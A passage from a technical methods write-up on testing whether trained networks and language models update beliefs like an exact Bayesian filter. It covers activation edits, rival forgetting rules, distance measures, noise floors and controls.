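| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.062 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.162 |

If a network's edits faded at the same rate as the hidden chain, every row would show 0.80. An accuracy of 0.6 gives the most tokens but is probably unusable, because a network that learned nothing about the state would lose only 0.001 nats. Accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8 are the best compromise.

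X trained networks on processes of this kind. The processes share a transition matrix with a mixing rate of 0.645, but their tokens range from informative to nearly useless. X scored edits only at the edited position, but the same processes could be used to test forgetting with an earlier edit and a deeper network.

The set should also include processes that forget more slowly than they mix. The ring of four states mixes at 0.707 per step, but its forgetting rate, which is the correct answer, is 0.894 when 10% of its tokens are wrong and 1 when none are. A two-state process with switching probability 0.146 and accuracy 0.8 also mixes at 0.707, but its forgetting rate is about 0.4.

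The noisy ring has about 35 usable tokens. But if each token has a 0.1 probability of being a naming token, which reveals the state, only one continuation in 40 goes that long without one. The experimenter can safely select those continuations because naming tokens are equally likely in every state, so their absence is not evidence about the state.

Processes in which the latest token nearly determines the next prediction are best avoided. When Dai and colleagues tested one such fast-mixing process, interventions based on three different prediction algorithms all strongly affected a language model's output, so the results could not distinguish among the algorithms.

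### What each rival predicts

The table compares the exact filter with five other rules a network might follow, again for the edit from 0.2 to 0.9. Under the power law, the gap after n tokens is proportional to (n + 1)⁻⁰·⁶. This exponent is typical of the prompt differences that Xiang measured in trained language models.

| Rule | Log-odds gap at the edit and after tokens 1, 1 and 2 | Typical gap after ten tokens | Does the gap depend on which tokens arrive? |
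|---|---|---|---|
| Exact filter | 3.58, 2.56, 1.53, 0.67 | Below 0.01 | Yes |
| Immediate re-reading of the tokens | 3.58, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No |
| Decay at the chain's mixing rate | 3.58, 2.87, 2.29, 1.83 | 0.38 | No |
| Window of the last M tokens | 0 after the edit, unless the edit also changes the network's record of a token; then 0 once that token leaves the window | 0 if M is ten or less | Yes, within the window |
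| Power law | 3.58, 2.36, 1.85, 1.56 | 0.85 | Hardly |
| No forgetting | 3.58, 3.58, 3.58, 3.58 | 3.58 | No |

One token after the edit, the gap distinguishes immediate re-reading from the rules that carry the edit forward. It barely distinguishes the exact filter from decay at the mixing rate, which is roughly how attention works in the one-layer networks of Piotrowski and colleagues. By the third token, the exact filter's gap is less than half the gap under mixing-rate or power-law decay. Telling those two apart takes longer sequences. After 40 tokens, the gap would be about 0.0005 under mixing-rate decay and about 0.39 under power-law decay.

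Smooth exponential decay of the belief gap is weak evidence for Bayesian updating, and on a single sequence it is evidence against Bayesian updating, because the gap decays irregularly under the exact filter. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) tested language models on dice rolls and Gaussian samples whose parameters shifted over time. The models' belief updates resembled Bayesian posteriors, but a filter that discounts older evidence exponentially, with a discount factor specific to each model, described them more accurately. If a network multiplies its old log-odds by a fixed factor at each step, its belief gap shrinks by that factor whichever tokens arrive.

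Varying the size of the edit also helps distinguish exact filtering from fixed discounting. After one token, the exact filter keeps 75% of the log-odds gap when a belief is edited from 0.2 to 0.5, 72% when it is edited from 0.2 to 0.9, and 53% when it is edited from 0.2 to 0.99. Fixed discounting would keep the same percentage for all three edits. Xiang found no such dependence on size for differences between prompts. In layer 11 of the trained Pythia-160m, the decay exponent was 0.69 when the prompts differed by one word and 0.70 when they were unrelated sentences.

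Changing the next token after the same edit tests whether the network combines the edited belief with new evidence. The edited belief of 0.9 should become 0.948 if the next token is a 1 and 0.532 if it is a 2. Shih and colleagues ran a similar check by changing the move that followed an edited state. The model's next state matched the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points under one set of rules and 68 under the other.

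A test can distinguish a window predictor from the exact filter only if the correct gap lasts longer than the window. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports that Qwen3.5-9B predicted four example processes about as well as the best predictor limited to a window of 4 to 11 tokens. After 11 tokens, the correct gap has practically vanished in the two-state process. In the noisy ring, about 29% of it remains, whereas a predictor with an 11-token window would have lost all of it.

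Later tokens cannot distinguish immediate re-reading from a failed edit, so that still depends on the check at the edited position.

### Why matching predictions do not identify the rule

Wen and colleagues proved in September 2026 that two update rules can drift ever further apart internally while their predictions converge. Their process has a fixed number of hidden states, each of which emits normally distributed numbers around its own mean. One rule is the exact filter. The other, which they call the radial filter, treats the log-odds as a vector and, at the switching step, shortens it and caps its length without changing its direction.

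As switching becomes rarer, the largest difference in log-odds between the exact and approximate switching steps compared earlier grows without limit. But when the two filters using these steps run on the same observations, for a time that grows with the logarithm of one over the switching probability, the expected KL divergence between their beliefs goes to zero. The state usually does not switch during that time, so both filters become almost certain of the same state.

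Wen and colleagues also tested simpler rules on a two-state version. One, the mixing-rate rule from the table, multiplies the log-odds by 1 − 2q and adds the new evidence. Another only adds evidence and never forgets. These rules also predicted well over a short horizon. On sequences of 8/q steps they did much worse, and at a switching probability of q = 1/256 the mixing-rate rule's predictions were 5.53 nats from the exact filter's.

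The mixing-rate rule fails because it becomes far too confident between switches. In a two-state process with token accuracy 0.8 and a switching probability of 1/256, its log-odds climb towards 106 on average. After a switch, it takes about 88 tokens to favour the new state, compared with about six for the exact filter. An experimenter who tested only short sequences with few switches could easily mistake this rule for the exact filter.

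Trained networks can show the same difference between short and long sequences. A state-space model made of two stacked Mamba blocks met the team's accuracy criterion at four of six switching probabilities on sequences of at most eight steps, but at only two on the long sequences. These experiments do not show that networks learn the radial rule. The theorem also concerns the limit of rare switching.

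The result weakens conclusions drawn from outputs alone. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) infers that a small transformer performs HMM filtering because its entropy tracks the exact filter's, even on sequences 2.5 times longer than those in training. Matching entropy is a weaker test than matching the whole distribution. In the two-state process, beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same entropy, as do the next-token distributions they imply, so comparing entropies would not detect an edit from one belief to the other.

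Edits help distinguish between the rules a network might be using because they give it beliefs that the tokens did not produce, where different rules are more likely to give different predictions. They do not always settle which rule it uses. If the decoded log-odds depart from the exact path while the predictions stay on it, the network may be using another rule whose errors do not affect its predictions on the sequences tested.

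### Distances and averages

Total variation is the best main measure because it is equally sensitive to reading errors at every belief. An error of 0.01 in a belief changes its log-odds by 0.04 near 0.5, by 0.2 near 0.95 and by 1.0 near 0.99, so log-odds gaps are reliable only when neither belief is close to certainty.

Total variation can also shrink when a network forgets nothing. In the worked example, a network that only added up evidence would keep a log-odds gap of 3.58 throughout, but its total variation gaps would be 0.70, 0.47, 0.19 and 0.47, because both beliefs approach certainty and then retreat from it. An experimenter who stopped after two tokens might wrongly conclude that the network forgets quickly. Comparing the network's gaps with those of the exact path at every position avoids this mistake, since the exact gaps are 0.70, 0.36, 0.12 and 0.16.

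KL divergence between predictions measures how much the edit raises the expected loss, but it is a poor measure of small belief gaps because it shrinks with the square of the gap. In the two-state process, a belief gap of 0.02 near even odds adds only about 0.0002 nats to the expected loss on the next token.

The experimenter should average the exact filter's gaps in the same way as the network's, including any rule for dropping data. Suppose the experimenter discards every continuation whose gap has fallen below 0.05 three tokens after the edit from 0.2 to 0.9. That removes two of the eight possible continuations, which together have a probability of 45%, and raises the mean gap from 0.13 to 0.20. The filter forgot fastest on these two continuations, so discarding them would make the network seem to forget more slowly than it does.

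### Noise floors

An edited network and its unedited copy share most of their errors, which largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Comparing the edited network only with the exact filter leaves those errors in. In the two-state example, the expected loss from the edit drops to 0.011 nats after three tokens, so ordinary prediction errors, such as the 0.02 nats that X allowed, could hide it.

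The experimenter can measure the floor by writing in the belief the network already holds and following the result over the same continuations. Any gap that appears is an error of the method. *Beliefs in feedback* adds three useful reference levels: the unedited network's own error, the score an edit with no effect would get, and the score against an unrelated sequence. It calculates them only for the next token, but the experimenter could repeat this at every position.

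The score for the share of the distance that an edit closes works only for the first few tokens, because the edited and unedited predictions soon become too similar. In the worked example, they are 0.34 apart at the edit, then 0.17, 0.06 and 0.08 apart, and the last two distances are close to the score's cut-off of 0.05.

Running more sequences does not lower the noise floor of an average distance, because distances cannot be negative and their random errors therefore do not cancel. If each reading of a belief has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, two identical beliefs will appear 0.023 apart on average, however many pairs the experimenter measures. Signed gaps between them do average to zero, which is why the line-fitting method above keeps the signs.

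Squaring an average causes a similar bias, because the result includes the variance of the random error divided by the number of sequences. With 16 sequences and an error standard deviation of 0.1 in each, a true gap of 0.02 would look like 0.032, and the decay would seem to level off. Xiang met this problem at long distances from the prompt and removed the bias by multiplying the differences from separate continuations and averaging the products, so that independent errors cancelled.

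### Controls

Random edits of equal size test whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Editing in a random direction is the less strict control. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* uses a stricter one, writing a random belief into the same subspace and scoring the output against the original target. The random belief did not move the predictions towards that target, so the original edit's effect depended on the particular belief written.

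A forgetting test should also track these control edits over later tokens. If random disturbances fade at the same rate as the edited belief, the rate probably reflects how attention spreads any signal. Repeating the test on an untrained network of the same design is another way to check this. It can also reveal a faulty probe, since in X, beliefs were almost as readable from untrained networks as from trained ones.

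The most informative control is to change the history itself. The experimenter picks two token sequences of equal length that lead to different beliefs, follows both with the same continuation, and measures the gap as before. Any network that predicts well should follow the exact path here, as it should when the experimenter replaces all past activations. If the measured gap doesn't match, either the network or the measurement is inaccurate, and the result of the edit means little. Trained language models often concentrate attention on the first token, so both histories should start with the same token, as in some of Xiang's comparisons.

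Blocking later positions' attention to the edited position can confirm that they use the edited belief through that route. If they do, the block should remove the effect. In one of the two settings studied by Shih and colleagues, a single attention connection carried 94% of the effect. In the other, no single component carried more than 24%, so failing to find one decisive connection does not show that the route is absent.

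### When the edit fades too fast

The most likely explanation is a weak or failed edit. Dai and colleagues found that a probe read the exact belief well in the language model OLMo-2-1B, but replacing the whole activation there had no effect on the output. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that an edit at one position and layer did not change a model's recommendations, while an edit across many positions and eight layers did. A null result after a narrow edit may therefore mean that the rest of the network still held the old belief.

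Later layers can also undo an edit before the next token arrives. *Gathered, Not Admitted* wrote values into different layers of a language model and measured them at higher layers. A value written into layer 33 had disappeared, about half of a value written into layer 36 survived, and values written into layer 39 or above survived fully. The paper infers that the higher layers recomputed the original value from the unedited text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* found a similar repair after edits to early layers. Measuring the belief in every layer above the edit would reveal such a repair.

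If the edit survives at its own position but not at the next, the network may be re-reading the tokens, which is not a mistake in inference. The real change of history helps test this, because its effect should follow the exact path even though the edit's effect vanishes.

A network may instead carry the belief but assume that the state switches too often, which would show in its unedited predictions. After a long run of 1s, a filter that assumes the correct switching probability of 0.1 gives another 1 a probability of 0.72, while a filter that assumes 0.2 gives it 0.65. The experimenter can estimate the network's assumed parameters from these predictions and use them to rerun the exact calculation. If the edited belief decays as the new calculation predicts, the network updates consistently but has learned the wrong process.

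### When the edit fades too slowly

An assumed switching probability that is too low slows forgetting, and the same check on unedited predictions applies. An edit that changed more than the current belief also slows forgetting. In a language model that has to learn the process from its context, the edit may have shifted the model's estimate of the process, which a correct updater would revise much more slowly than the current belief.

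An edit can also persist because later positions keep attending to the edited vector without updating it properly. This can be tested by making the edit at different positions while keeping the two beliefs and the later tokens the same. The exact filter predicts the same decay at every position. Under uniform attention, the edited position's share of attention falls by 40% between one and five tokens after an edit at position 5, but by only 7% after an edit at position 50.

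An oversized edit might last for a similar reason. Shih and colleagues found that two successful steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the activations they were meant to connect. Edits of natural size at the same place had little effect. An experimenter should compare the length of the edit with the distance between real activations that represent the two beliefs, then repeat the test with an edit as long as that distance.

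A gap that levels off instead of shrinking may just be the noise floor. If the edit that writes in the network's existing belief produces a gap of the same size at the same positions, the remaining gap is not evidence that the network retains any of the edit.
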